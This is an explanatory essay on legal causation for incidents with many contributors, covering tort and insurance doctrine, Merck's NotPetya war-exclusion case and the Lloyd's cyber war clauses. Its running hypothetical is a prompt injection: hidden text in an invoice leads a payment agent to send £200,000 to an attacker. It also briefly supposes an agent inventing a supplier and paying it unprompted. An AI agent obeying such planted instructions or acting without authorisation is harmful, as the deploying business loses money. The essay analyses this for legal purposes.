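# Assigning the cause of AI incidents when many agents and people contribute

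## How law decides which of several causes counts

In law, causation is the connection between conduct and a loss that makes someone answerable for the loss. Most losses have several contributors, so a judge, insurer or investigator who names "the cause" has picked one or a few factors out of many. Philosophers and lawyers call this cause selection. Artificial intelligence makes it harder because many AI systems now work as agents, which pursue goals by taking actions themselves through software tools or machines, often alongside other agents and several people. The rules for picking a cause are mostly much older than AI, and judges developed many of them in disputes over fires, railways and ships.

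In this hypothetical incident, the law has to decide among several causes of one loss. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An attacker sends an invoice with a line of hidden text instructing the agent to pay £200,000 into a new account. The agent prepares the transfer, and an employee approves it without reading it. The bank normally compares the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, but bank staff have switched that check off, and the money is gone by evening. The developer is the company that built the AI model, and the deployer is the wholesaler, which uses the model in its business.

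"What caused this?" runs five questions together:

| Question | Name | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Attribution | Who wrote the hidden text? |
| Would the loss have happened anyway? | Factual cause | Would the money have gone if the employee had read the transfer? |
| Which cause counts in law? | Proximate cause | Is the bank responsible for a loss that a criminal set in motion? |
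| Who pays how much? | Apportionment | How much of the £200,000 falls on the bank, the developer and the wholesaler? |
| What should change? | Prevention | Should the agent ignore instructions that it finds inside invoices? |

One of these questions can be answered without the others. For example, even if the wholesaler never learns the attacker's name, it may still be able to prove that the bank's check would have stopped the payment.

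### Would the loss have happened anyway?

Courts usually start with the but-for test. Under this test, a contributor is a but-for cause if, with everything else unchanged, the loss would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal law and tort (the civil law of wrongs).

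In the invoice case, all four contributors probably pass this test. Without the hidden text, the agent would have paid the right supplier, and if the agent had not obeyed the text, it would have been harmless. A careful employee would have spotted the new account, and a working check would have caught the wrong name. Many other things would also pass, including the developer's decision to sell the model at all. In *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023), England's Court of Appeal described this problem as "a countless number of false positives". The test removes irrelevant factors but doesn't rank the ones that remain.

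The but-for test also requires proof about events that never happened. In an American case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a crewman fell from a tug and drowned, and there was no life preserver on board to throw. Showing that the missing life preserver caused his death would require showing that someone would have thought to throw one, thrown it in time, and thrown it far enough. The same doubt applies to the employee. A person who reads forty transfers a day might have read this one and still approved it.

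The but-for test fails in a different way under overdetermination, when more causes were present than the outcome needed. For example, two people each light a fire, and the fires join and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so under the test neither fire caused the destruction. Courts have found this conclusion absurd.

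The usual fix is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition *c* is a cause of an outcome *e* if some set of conditions, all actually present, was enough to produce *e* but would not have been enough without *c*. Other sets may also have been enough. In the case of the two fires, the first fire, dry timber, oxygen and a standing house were enough to produce the outcome without the second fire. Without the first fire, the rest of that set would not have been enough, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause too. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* credits the test to a 1985 article by the American legal scholar Richard Wright. Wright built on a very similar idea in the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote *Causation in the Law* (1959).

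The test also separates a cause from something that would have caused the harm if something else had not caused it first. If the second fire arrives after the first has destroyed the house, it does not belong to any sufficient set, because such a set must include a house that is still standing. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) gives the example of someone who drinks a lethal poison and is beheaded with an axe before it takes effect. The poison did not cause the death, because the process by which it kills was never completed.

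The case of three factors, any two of which are enough to cause the harm, is more important for incidents with many contributors. No single factor is a but-for cause, since the other two would have caused the harm without it. But each is a necessary element of a sufficient pair, so it counts as a cause under NESS. Courts impose liability here too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Applying NESS requires knowing which combinations would have been enough, and in a system with hundreds of parts that can be much harder to establish than the answer to a single but-for question. NESS also gives a yes or no answer, while the degree of responsibility that computer scientists have since proposed is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close a contributor came to being a but-for cause.

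Some lawyers have defended the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail, specifying the minute at which the house burned and the pattern of debris. Each fire then becomes necessary to the exact result. Wright and Puppe object that this method can turn anything into a cause. If the description mentions that the victim was wearing a hat, the hat becomes necessary to the injury. The Australian judge Edelman (2015), in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, also rejects the method, but holds that causation should mean only necessity. On that view, a court may still make both fire-setters pay, but it should admit that it is making an exception to the causal requirement. The practical difference is small for two fire-setters, but it grows when there are hundreds of contributors and none of them was individually necessary.

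Courts treat failures to act differently from actions, which matters for any system with layers of safeguards. In the invoice case, either safeguard alone would have stopped the payment, so each failure was a but-for cause. Suppose instead that stopping the payment required the employee to raise an alarm and someone at the bank to answer it, but the employee raised none and nobody at the bank was on duty. Each failure was then sufficient for the loss, and neither was necessary. Two arsonists whose fires were each sufficient would both be liable. For two such omissions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly hold neither party liable, even where both had a duty to act.

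### Which cause counts in tort

After a court finds the factual causes of a loss, it still has to choose among them. A proximate cause is a contributing cause that the law treats as responsible for the loss. In tort, a loss can have several proximate causes, and the tests for finding them overlap.

One test, foreseeability, is whether the defendant could have foreseen harm of this kind when acting. Another, scope of the risk, is whether the harm came from the danger that made the conduct careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who drops a can of nitroglycerin. Dropping it is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a bystander's toe and the bystander bleeds to death, the death is outside the scope of the risk. The invoice loss is well within the scope of the risk in its own case, because a bank compares names specifically to keep money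 out of the wrong account.

The bank has a better argument in the doctrine of superseding causes, which are later acts or events that relieve an earlier actor of legal responsibility. Suppose a man sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that it will kill a guard. The fuse goes out, a passing stranger relights it for fun, and the guard dies. Under the standard doctrine, the bomber did not legally cause the death. A later person's act supersedes only if they act independently and voluntarily and are a responsible adult in their right mind. They must usually also have intended the harm or been reckless about it, and negligence is not enough.

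In the invoice case, the employee's approval was only careless, so it relieves nobody of responsibility. The attacker meets every condition, and the bank and the developer can both point to a deliberate crime that came after their own lapses. But some courts also ask whether the intervening act was foreseeable, which counts against the bank and the developer because payment checks exist to catch fraud. I expect most of the argument in court to be about foreseeability.

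Hart and Honoré recognised two kinds of event that break a causal chain: free, informed and voluntary human actions, and freak coincidences. An AI agent that obeys a planted instruction is not a human actor, and its obedience is not a freak coincidence to anyone who knows of such attacks. Under their scheme, the agent's act would probably not break the chain, so the people behind the agent could still be liable.

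The difference between misuse and misaligned behaviour is therefore important. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misaligned behaviour is harmful conduct by an AI system that its developer and user did not intend. The invoice case has elements of both, because the attacker exploited the agent and the agent did what neither the developer nor the wholesaler wanted. If there were no attacker and the agent invented a supplier and paid it unprompted, the developer would have no criminal to name as a superseding cause.

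Scholars disagree about whether proximate cause is a matter of fact. According to *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992), Hart and Honoré held that courts rely on distinctions people already draw in ordinary causal judgments. Sceptics think courts are making policy decisions and describing them in causal terms, and some old rules support their view. For a time, a railway whose sparks burned down a town had to pay only for the houses that the sparks lit directly, a limit that courts justified as protection for a young industry. Wright and Puppe want lawyers to use causal words only for factual cause and to call the rest "scope of liability", as the American Law Institute now does in its influential summary of US tort law.

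### Who pays, and what to change

Apportionment divides liability among several responsible parties, usually in percentages. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the £200,000 invoice loss to the attacker, 30% to the bank and 20% to the wholesaler for its employee's carelessness. If each party owes only its own share, the wholesaler recovers £60,000 from the bank and nothing from an attacker it cannot find. Under joint and several liability, the injured party can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. The wholesaler could then recover £160,000 from the bank, after a deduction for the wholesaler's own fault, and the bank would have to pursue the attacker for the attacker's £100,000 share. If the attacker is never found, the bank bears that share instead of the wholesaler.

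These percentages don't determine what to change. The cheapest remedy might be a new setting in the agent, even if the developer owes nothing. Some legal economists would link liability to prevention by holding liable whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply, whether or not that party caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causation then has no obvious role. Anyone who thinks tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the harm they caused will reject this approach.

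### The dominant cause in insurance

Insurance law and tort law use "proximate cause" differently. *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law* notes that in writing on tort, the term means legal cause as opposed to factual cause. An insurance dispute need not involve wrongdoing. The judge interprets the contract to decide whether the dominant or effective cause of the loss was a peril that the policy covers.

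Nineteenth-century courts tended to look for the cause nearest in time to the harm. *Getting to grips with the proximate cause when thinking about causation* (2024), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, describes an 1881 case in which a man had an epileptic seizure at Waterloo Station, fell from the platform and was killed by a train. The court held that the train, not the seizure, caused his death, so his accident insurance paid out.

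The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected nearness in time as the test for which cause counts in *Leyland Shipping Co Ltd v Norwich Union Fire Insurance Society Ltd* (1918). A German submarine torpedoed a ship 25 miles from Le Havre. Tugs helped it into the outer harbour, where a gale knocked it against the quay. The harbour authorities feared it would sink there and block the quay, so they ordered it to a berth by the breakwater. For two days it grounded at each ebb tide and floated again at each flood tide. Then its bulkheads gave way and it sank.

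The policy covered perils of the sea but excluded all consequences of hostilities. The owners argued that the grounding had caused the loss, while the insurers blamed the torpedo. The Lords sided with the insurers, so the owners recovered nothing. Lord Shaw said that "the cause which is truly proximate is that which is proximate in efficiency." Wind, tide and the harbour authorities' order had all come after the torpedo, but the damage it did was still the proximate cause of the loss.

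Judges have since made "efficiency" somewhat less vague. The Court of Appeal asks whether the peril made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events, a test it takes from the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021). Intervening human actions do not generally stop the peril from counting as the cause, unless they were wholly unreasonable or erratic.

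One loss can therefore have different proximate causes in different proceedings. Suppose the wholesaler's policy covers computer fraud. A judge deciding a claim on that policy could find that the hidden text was the dominant cause of the loss. In a suit against the bank, another judge could find that the disabled check was a proximate cause of the same loss. The findings are compatible because the first judge is deciding what the insurer promised to cover, while the second is deciding whether the bank is liable for its carelessness.

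The harder insurance disputes involve concurrent causes, two or more causes that together bring about one loss. Suppose the policy also excludes payments that an employee has approved. Three rules then give different results:

- The dominant cause governs. If the hidden text clearly outweighed the approval, the insurer pays.
- When two causes are about equal and the policy excludes one of them, the exclusion defeats cover. If the text and the approval mattered about equally, the wholesaler bears the loss.
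- An anti-concurrent-causation clause excludes a loss if an excluded cause contributed at all, whatever else did. One careless click is then enough to defeat the claim.

The first two are default rules of English law, which the parties can contract out of. DLA Piper notes that insurers often do so with the words "directly or indirectly", which loosen the required link between cause and loss. Clifford Chance (2024), another law firm, describes a case in which a sharp object punctured a fuel pipe at an English garage, and the leak contaminated the premises and closed the business. The policy excluded damage "caused by pollution or contamination". The Court of Appeal held, by two judges to one, that "caused by" meant proximately caused by, that the puncture was the proximate cause, and that the exclusion therefore did not apply. Elsewhere in the policy the insurer had written "directly or indirectly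 caused by", and the court treated the contrast as evidence that the pollution exclusion was meant to be narrower.

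## Merck's NotPetya claim and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled more than 40,000 computers at Merck, a pharmaceutical company based in New Jersey. Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion. The software had arrived through a Ukrainian accounting program, and Western governments blamed Russia's military. Merck claimed on its property insurance, but most of its insurers refused to pay, citing a war exclusion in their policies, which removes cover for losses from war or hostile acts of states.

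The attack predates AI agents, but its contributors resemble those in the invoice case: an attacker, a supplier with doubtful security, software that automatically accepted what the supplier sent, and a company whose network spread the damage. The New Jersey courts decided who should bear the loss without ranking these contributors or deciding who the attacker was.

### How NotPetya reached Merck

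Companies doing business in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. Merck ran it on a server in its Ukrainian office. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, described the intrusion in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), drawing on Merck's internal investigation. Before 14 April 2017, intruders got into M.E.Doc's source code and the system its maker used to send updates to customers. They added hidden backdoors that let them run their own commands on customers' networks. Merck's server checked for new versions automatically, so it downloaded the altered updates. The intruders could then gather information from Merck's systems, and they disguised this traffic as ordinary update checks.

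On 27 June NotPetya came in through the same program, encrypting data and leaving machines unusable. Within 90 seconds it had infected about 10,000 machines on Merck's network, and within five minutes about 20,000. Merck said production facilities and critical software went offline, which disrupted manufacturing, research and sales. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. But no decryption key existed, according to *What is Hostile or Warlike?* by the law firm Kennedys, so paying could not recover the data.

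Strong evidence links Russia's military to NotPetya. In February 2018 the White House called NotPetya part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine, and several allied governments also blamed Russia. In October 2020 a federal grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania. Kroll, a consultancy that the insurers hired, concluded "with high confidence" that the attackers very likely worked for Russia or on its behalf.

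M.E.Doc's maker may have made the intrusion easier. The head of Ukraine's cyber police told the Associated Press that the company's employees had ignored repeated warnings from antivirus firms and would face criminal responsibility (Carrier Management, 2017). Another Ukrainian official said that nobody had updated M.E.Doc's servers since 2013. According to Fortune (2017), the maker replied that this remark concerned a disk used to store software updates. Even if both officials were right, it is uncertain whether the company's neglect was a but-for cause, because better security might not have kept out a military intelligence agency.

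The other links pass the but-for test more easily. Without the hackers there would have been no malware, and without the altered updates it would not have entered through Merck's Ukrainian server. The malware then spread worldwide through that server's connections to the rest of Merck's network. More than 80% of Merck's losses occurred in the United States, according to *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (Liberatore, 2023).

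### What the insurers had to prove

Merck had bought "all risks" property insurance, which covers physical loss from any cause that the policy does not exclude. Its policies together provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible, and they expressly treated the corruption of computer data and software as physical loss. According to *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Pastor and Strutt, 2023), a submission for four trade associations that supported Merck, the insurers accepted that the basic cover extended to the loss. The remaining question was whether the war exclusion applied, and under New Jersey law the insurers had to prove that it did.

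The exclusion removed cover for loss "caused by hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by certain actors. The insurers therefore had to show that one of those actors was responsible, that the act was hostile or warlike, and that it caused the loss.

The exclusion applied only if the actor was a government, a military force or an agent of either. It covered governments "de jure or de facto", meaning those with legal authority and those that held power only in practice. On attribution, Merck argued that the origins of NotPetya were unclear and that the insurers could not meet their burden of proof. The insurers first raised the exclusion expressly in March 2018, a month after the White House blamed Russia, and most of them denied the claim that August.

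The exclusion applied only to a "hostile or warlike" act. It covered peacetime as well as war, so the insurers could rely on it without a declared war, but they had to show that planting malware in accounting software was hostile or warlike.

Finally, the action had to have caused the loss, and here the wording favoured the insurers. A further sentence, an anti-concurrent-causation clause, applied the exclusion "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any other sequence" (reproduced by Kennedys and in Masters (2022), in *Insurance in Times of War*). If a court had found that the Russian operation was a hostile action that contributed to the loss, Merck would have recovered nothing from these insurers, even if M.E.Doc's poor security had been an equal or greater cause.

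An anti-concurrent-causation clause applies only once the insurer has proved that one of the contributing causes is excluded. It does not widen the meaning of "hostile or warlike action". The insurers lost on that meaning, so they had no excluded cause to which the clause could apply. The Appellate Division did not discuss the clause.

### The trial court's ruling on traditional warfare

Judge Thomas Walsh granted Merck partial summary judgment on 6 December 2021, deciding part of the case without a trial. A judge can do this only if no genuine dispute of fact could change the result. The court papers became public on 13 January 2022 (Dyson, 2022), so some accounts give that date for the ruling.

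By Masters's account, Walsh began with dictionaries and found that the only reasonable meaning of "warlike" required action between nation states, and that "hostile" meant characteristic of an enemy. He then observed that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything close to these facts. Both sides knew that cyberattacks, including some by states, were becoming more common, yet insurers had kept virtually the same wording for years. Walsh held that Merck could therefore expect the exclusion to apply "only to traditional forms of warfare".

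Kennedys, writing from the insurers' side, called the decision wrong. The exclusion does not contain the word "traditional". It does not mention bombs, aeroplanes or rockets either, yet nobody would expect an insurer to list them before it could exclude an air raid. Kennedys also pointed out that a judge who distinguishes traditional warfare from cyberattacks has partly conceded that cyberattacks are another kind of warfare. Nearly all of the precedents dated from before the internet.

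The point about bombs is a good answer to any rule that an exclusion must contain the word "cyber", but it gives less support to the claim that NotPetya was warlike. A bombing raid is recognisably military whatever the policy lists, whereas an altered update to tax software could come from a state, a criminal gang or a teenager. Kennedys' complaint that the judge had neglected the word "hostile" was stronger, and the insurers built their appeal around that word.

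### The Appellate Division's ruling on military action

By the time of the appeal, many insurers had settled. Eight remained, with $699,475,000 in dispute, which was just under 40% of Merck's cover. They conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya but argued that "hostile" should have its broadest meaning. On their reading, the exclusion applied to any government action that reflected ill will or a desire to harm.

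On 1 May 2023 a three-judge panel of the Appellate Division unanimously rejected the insurers' reading. Judge Heidi Currier wrote that the exclusion "requires the involvement of military action" and did not extend to every government act motivated by ill will. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges thought the insurers were stretching "hostile" to "its outer limit". Under the insurers' reading, the war exclusion would apply even if government agents broke into a Merck laboratory and smashed the equipment out of spite, though few people would call that an act of war.

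The judges held that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a non-military company that supplied accounting software to non-military customers, whether a private actor or a government had launched it. Merck could therefore have won even if it had lost the argument about Russia's involvement. The judges noted in a footnote that the parties disputed who was behind the attack and that the trial court had not needed to decide. No one had to decide whether the hackers, M.E.Doc or Merck's network was the dominant cause either, because none of them was an excluded cause.

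For support, the judges turned to earlier disputes over war and insurance:

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Vanderbilt* (1920) | A German submarine sank the *Lusitania*, killing a civilian passenger | War exclusion applied |
| *Queen Insurance* (1922) | Two ships in a wartime convoy collided through faulty navigation | War-risk policy did not cover the loss |
| *Stanbery* (1953) | A mine killed an American soldier in Korea | Korea counted as a war, though Congress had not declared one |
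| *International Dairy* (1970) | A military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and started a fire | War exclusion applied |
| *Pan American* (1974) | Armed hijackers took an airliner, which was destroyed after those aboard had left | War exclusion did not apply |
| *Holiday Inns* (1983) | Factional fighting damaged a hotel in Beirut | War exclusion did not apply |
| *Diamond Shamrock* (1992) | Veterans claimed for injuries from Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War | War exclusion applied |
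| *Universal Cable* (2019) | Hamas rockets fired into Israel caused an American company losses | War exclusions did not apply |

The judges concluded that courts had never applied such exclusions outside a clear war or concerted military action. That is a fair summary, but the cases are less like NotPetya than it suggests. In *Pan American*, *Holiday Inns* and *Universal Cable*, the insurers lost largely because the people who did the damage were not acting for a government, whereas Merck's insurers said the NotPetya attackers were. The flare case was also difficult for Merck. The exclusion applied because the aircraft had dropped the flare as part of a military operation, even though nobody had aimed at the milk plant and its owner was a civilian business.

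The judges' closest comparison was with *Queen Insurance*, in which two ships collided while sailing in convoy for protection during the First World War. The war was a but-for cause of the collision, because without it the ships would not have been sailing so close together. The federal appeals court held that this was not enough, because the war-risk policy covered only losses that hostilities had proximately caused, not their remote consequences. The voyage was commercial, and bad navigation had caused the crash. The Appellate Division reasoned that NotPetya was similarly "not sufficiently linked to a military action or objective".

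This comparison is loose because, in the convoy case, a separate mistake by the navigators came between the war and the damage. Nothing similar came between NotPetya and the damage to Merck's computers, which the malware encrypted as its makers had designed it to. If NotPetya was a hostile act, it looks more like the torpedo in *Leyland Shipping*, which remained the proximate cause of the sinking even though wind and tide contributed. The convoy case is a precedent about remote causes, but it was used to support a conclusion about what kind of act NotPetya was. It helps Merck only if the attack was itself outside the fighting between Russia and Ukraine, as the cargo voyage was outside the naval war.

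### The insurers' best case

At the hearing in February 2023, a lawyer for the insurer AIG called Merck's losses "collateral damage" from an operation meant to cripple Ukraine's government and main businesses. Menapace and Kennedy (2023) made this argument most fully in *Brief for Amici Curiae Experts in International Law*, when the insurers sought a further appeal. They wrote for five experts who had worked for bodies including the US Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command.

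The experts first pointed out that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since Russian forces occupied part of eastern Ukraine in 2014. When a state's military launches a destructive cyberattack on its enemy during such a conflict, the law of war treats the attack as a method of warfare, even if it strikes civilians. The experts also disputed the Appellate Division's description of the target. M.E.Doc had almost no strategic value as a company. The GRU used its software to reach a much wider set of Ukrainian targets, in order to damage the economy that paid for Ukraine's defence and to lower morale. The lack of any way to recover the data also suggested that the aim was damage rather than ransom, because criminals who want ransoms have reason to restore the files of those who pay.

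They also argued that if a missile had destroyed Merck's computers, everyone would accept that the event could be a hostile or warlike act, even if the missile had been aimed at something nearby. In their view, malware that leaves the machines equally useless should be treated the same way.

Menapace and Kennedy asked the state supreme court for a trial, not for a finding that Russia was responsible, on the ground that the lower courts had assumed facts that the parties disputed. This identified a real weakness in the ruling. The judges had described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective", but it is difficult to judge the attackers' objective without knowing who they were. If GRU officers released NotPetya to weaken Ukraine in a war, the attack arguably had a military objective and could satisfy the court's test.

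Merck's lawyer, Mark Mosier, told the Appellate Division that even if some cyberattacks could amount to acts of war, putting malware in accounting software and interrupting a company's business did not, whoever the attackers were. Four international lawyers supporting Merck added that "war" and "hostilities" had long meant armed force between states, and that the US government had been careful not to broaden those terms to include malicious cyber activity. One of the four, Chimène Keitner, later warned in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation* that definitions adopted in insurance cases might spread to other fields.

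Both groups of experts were answering a slightly different question from the one before the court. The law of war determines which rules bind armed forces, while the insurance dispute was about what a drug company and its insurers had agreed in a contract. The Korean War case in the table had held that "war" in a private contract should have its ordinary meaning, not a technical one. At the hearing, Judge Currier asked in everyday terms how the attack could have been a warlike action if so much of the damage was in the United States. The insurers could have cited the flare that burned the milk plant, which also did damage away from the enemy forces it was meant to expose. But a milk plant five miles from wartime Saigon is much closer to a battlefield than an office in New Jersey, and the further the damage is from the fighting, the harder it is for an ordinary reader of the policy to see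 it as war damage.

### Whether the insurers should have rewritten the clause

Policyholders replied that the insurers could have used clearer words. Pastor and Strutt pointed to CL380, a standard clause available since 2003, which excluded any loss to which the use of a computer "as a means of inflicting harm" had contributed, directly or indirectly. CL380 applied regardless of the attacker's identity or motives, so it would have defeated Merck's claim without any argument about Russia or war. Some of Merck's insurers had put cyber exclusions in their policies before NotPetya. None of the eight that fought the appeal had done so, and their policies expressly covered damage to data.

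Laura Foggan, representing an insurers' trade association, told the Appellate Division that nobody could reasonably expect an insurer to list every action within a "categorical exclusion". She argued that if courts refused to apply general words to new inventions, they would cast doubt on other exclusions of this kind. Her argument has some merit, because an insurer might leave out CL380 to cover ordinary hacking while still believing that the war exclusion applied to attacks by states. The absence of CL380 therefore doesn't prove that the insurers meant to cover NotPetya. But they had to show that their exclusion clearly applied, and they had chosen not to use wording that would have removed any doubt.

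Pastor and Strutt also relied on what the industry did and said after the attack. In November 2021, Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, published four model exclusions with separate definitions of "war" and "cyber operation". Pastor and Strutt called this a tacit admission that the old wording did not cover cyberattacks. That goes too far, because a careful insurer might rewrite a clause to avoid another lawsuit. Remarks by people in the industry are better evidence that the old clause was unclear. In 2018 an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurer, called applying war exclusions to cyberattacks a "gray area". The broker Marsh wrote that the exclusion should apply only to attacks with consequences comparable to those of military force. New Jersey courts resolve ambiguous insurance wording in favour of the buyer, so Merck would have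 needed to show only that the clause was ambiguous.

The insurers' trade association wanted an exception to that rule for sophisticated buyers. Kennedys similarly complained that the trial judge had treated a company with Merck's market power as if it had no say in the contract. Pastor and Strutt answered that, with such an exception, the same standard clause would mean one thing for a homeowner and another for a large company, and courts would have to hold hearings on how sophisticated each buyer was.

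Lawyers who advise insurers accepted the appeal ruling more readily than the first decision. DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) described the trial judgment as "sparsely reasoned" and credited the Appellate Division with a more detailed analysis. The law firm told insurers that even proof of Russian responsibility would not have been enough for the exclusion to apply. It said they would have to write explicit terms into their policies to exclude state-backed cyberattacks unconnected to war or military action.

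### Two settlements

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal but never ruled on it (Insurance Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024). On 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, three insurers told the court that the argument would not go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024). The settlement terms are confidential, so it is not publicly known how much of the roughly $700 million the insurers paid. The court dismissed the appeals on 26 January, which left the Appellate Division's decision in place (*Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2024).

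A second NotPetya dispute had come closer to a full hearing of the facts. The food company Mondelez lost more than 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed $100 million from Zurich American, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. Its policy expressly covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". According to Masters, Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million, then denied the claim under a war exclusion on 1 June 2018. It withdrew the denial in July but denied the claim again on 9 October. Mondelez sued in Illinois the next day.

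Zurich's clause was a little broader than the one in Merck's policies. It excluded loss "directly or indirectly" caused by hostile or warlike action, and it included anti-concurrent-causation wording. But it still required "hostile or warlike action", so Zurich faced the same difficulty as Merck's insurers. The parties also disputed how to count causes. Mondelez said that NotPetya had struck one set of its servers on 22 June and another on 27 June. If those were two separate events, more than one policy limit might apply.

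A jury began hearing the case in October 2022. Wood (2022) reported in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* that the companies settled on 27 October, the day the two-week trial was due to close. They did not disclose the terms.

### What the disputes left undecided

Neither case produced a finding that Russia carried out the attack, so insurers still had no guidance on how much proof of attribution a civil court would require, or whether government statements and an untested indictment would be enough.

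The Appellate Division also refused the insurers' request to define which cyberattacks a traditional war exclusion would cover. Some could meet its test, which requires the action to be "clearly connected to war or, at least, to a military action or objective". If an army used malware to disable its enemy's military communications during an invasion, and the malware then spread to a drug company on another continent, the attack would have an obvious military objective. The court would then have to decide whether the company's loss was a proximate result of that attack or a remote one, as in the convoy collision. It would also have to decide how far an anti-concurrent-causation clause changes the answer, since there was no ruling on that point in Merck's case.

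Keitner doubts that the exact question in the two cases will come up again, because many insurers have since rewritten their exclusions to specify which cyberattacks they cover.

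## The new cyber war clauses, tested on an espionage campaign run with AI

Much of that rewriting took place at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups called syndicates sell insurance. In August 2022, Lloyd's told the syndicates that every standalone cyber policy that began or renewed from 31 March 2023 would have to exclude certain state-backed attacks.

Lloyd's feared that a single attack could bring claims from a great many policyholders at once. In a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), Lloyd's reasoned that states may design cyberattacks to disrupt other states, though it accepted that some state-backed attacks pose no such danger. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a compliant exclusion must at least:

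- exclude losses from war, unless another clause in the policy already does
- exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function
- make clear whether cover continues for computers outside the impaired state
- give a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state.

Insurers outside Lloyd's do not have to comply. Many still use war exclusions worded much like one from before the Second World War, so a dispute like Merck's could arise again under their policies.

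### The four model clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association's four model exclusions of November 2021 are numbered LMA5564 to LMA5567. The association replaced them in January 2023 with new versions, each of which has the letter A or B after its number. All of them exclude cyberattacks that a state carries out as part of a war. They differ in how they treat attacks outside war:

| Clause | State cyberattacks outside war that it excludes |
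|---|---|
| LMA5564 | All of them, whatever their size |
| LMA5565 and LMA5566 | Those that do major harm to a state, wherever the policyholder's computers are |
| LMA5567 | Those that do major harm to a state, but only for computers inside that state |

Syndicates may write their own clauses instead. But since January 2025, Lloyd's has barred them from using an ordinary cyber policy to cover wartime cyberattacks on computers outside the warring states. They must offer such cover explicitly, for example as a separate product. One syndicate, Antares, backed a new cyber war policy for operators of critical infrastructure in the United States (Recamara, 2026, *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*).

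The most common model clause is LMA5567, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023). The current text, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dates from 18 January 2023. It applies to a "cyber operation", which means that a state uses a computer system, or directs or controls its use, to disrupt a system, block access to it, or copy, remove, manipulate or destroy information.

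Copying was added recently. The original *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, of 25 November 2021, listed only disrupting, denying, degrading, manipulating and destroying information. A spy who copies a file and leaves it intact arguably does none of these, so the original clause may not have applied to pure espionage.

Outside war, LMA5567 excludes a cyber operation only if it makes some country an "impacted state". This means the operation has a "major detrimental impact" on the country's security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as finance, health care or utilities. The clause does not define "major detrimental impact". "We still don't have an explanation for that," Brian Warszona of the insurance broker Marsh told S&P Global. S&P Global also reported the association's position that specific language elsewhere in the clause makes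 the meaning clear. That language identifies the essential services, but it does not specify how many hospitals must close, or for how long. Simmons & Simmons asks whether the exclusion would still apply if a state quickly restored its security.

Under LMA5567, the threshold exclusion does not apply to computers physically outside an impacted state, whatever the nationality of their owner. This exception includes computers belonging to the policyholder's service providers, but it does not extend to attacks that form part of a war. LMA5565 and LMA5566 also contained the exception for a few days in January 2023. *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updates* (2023) explains that the association removed it from those two clauses because it had been included in error.

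The association also narrowed the causal wording. The 2021 version excluded any loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through or in consequence of" a listed event. The 2023 version excludes only "that part of" a loss "arising from" a cyber operation, and keeps "directly or indirectly" for war alone. Suppose a cyberattack closes a factory for three days and an unrelated power cut closes it for two more. Under the newer wording, the insurer should still pay for the two days lost to the power cut. The change helps less when two causes produce a single loss, because there is no separate part for the insurer to pay. This could happen if malware gets in because the company ignored a security warning.

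### Proving which state did it

The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, including that a state was behind the attack. The 2021 version gave most weight to whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located had blamed another state. While that government was still deciding, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and it paid nothing in the meantime. If the government took unreasonably long, did not attribute the attack or said it could not, the insurer had to prove state involvement with other evidence.

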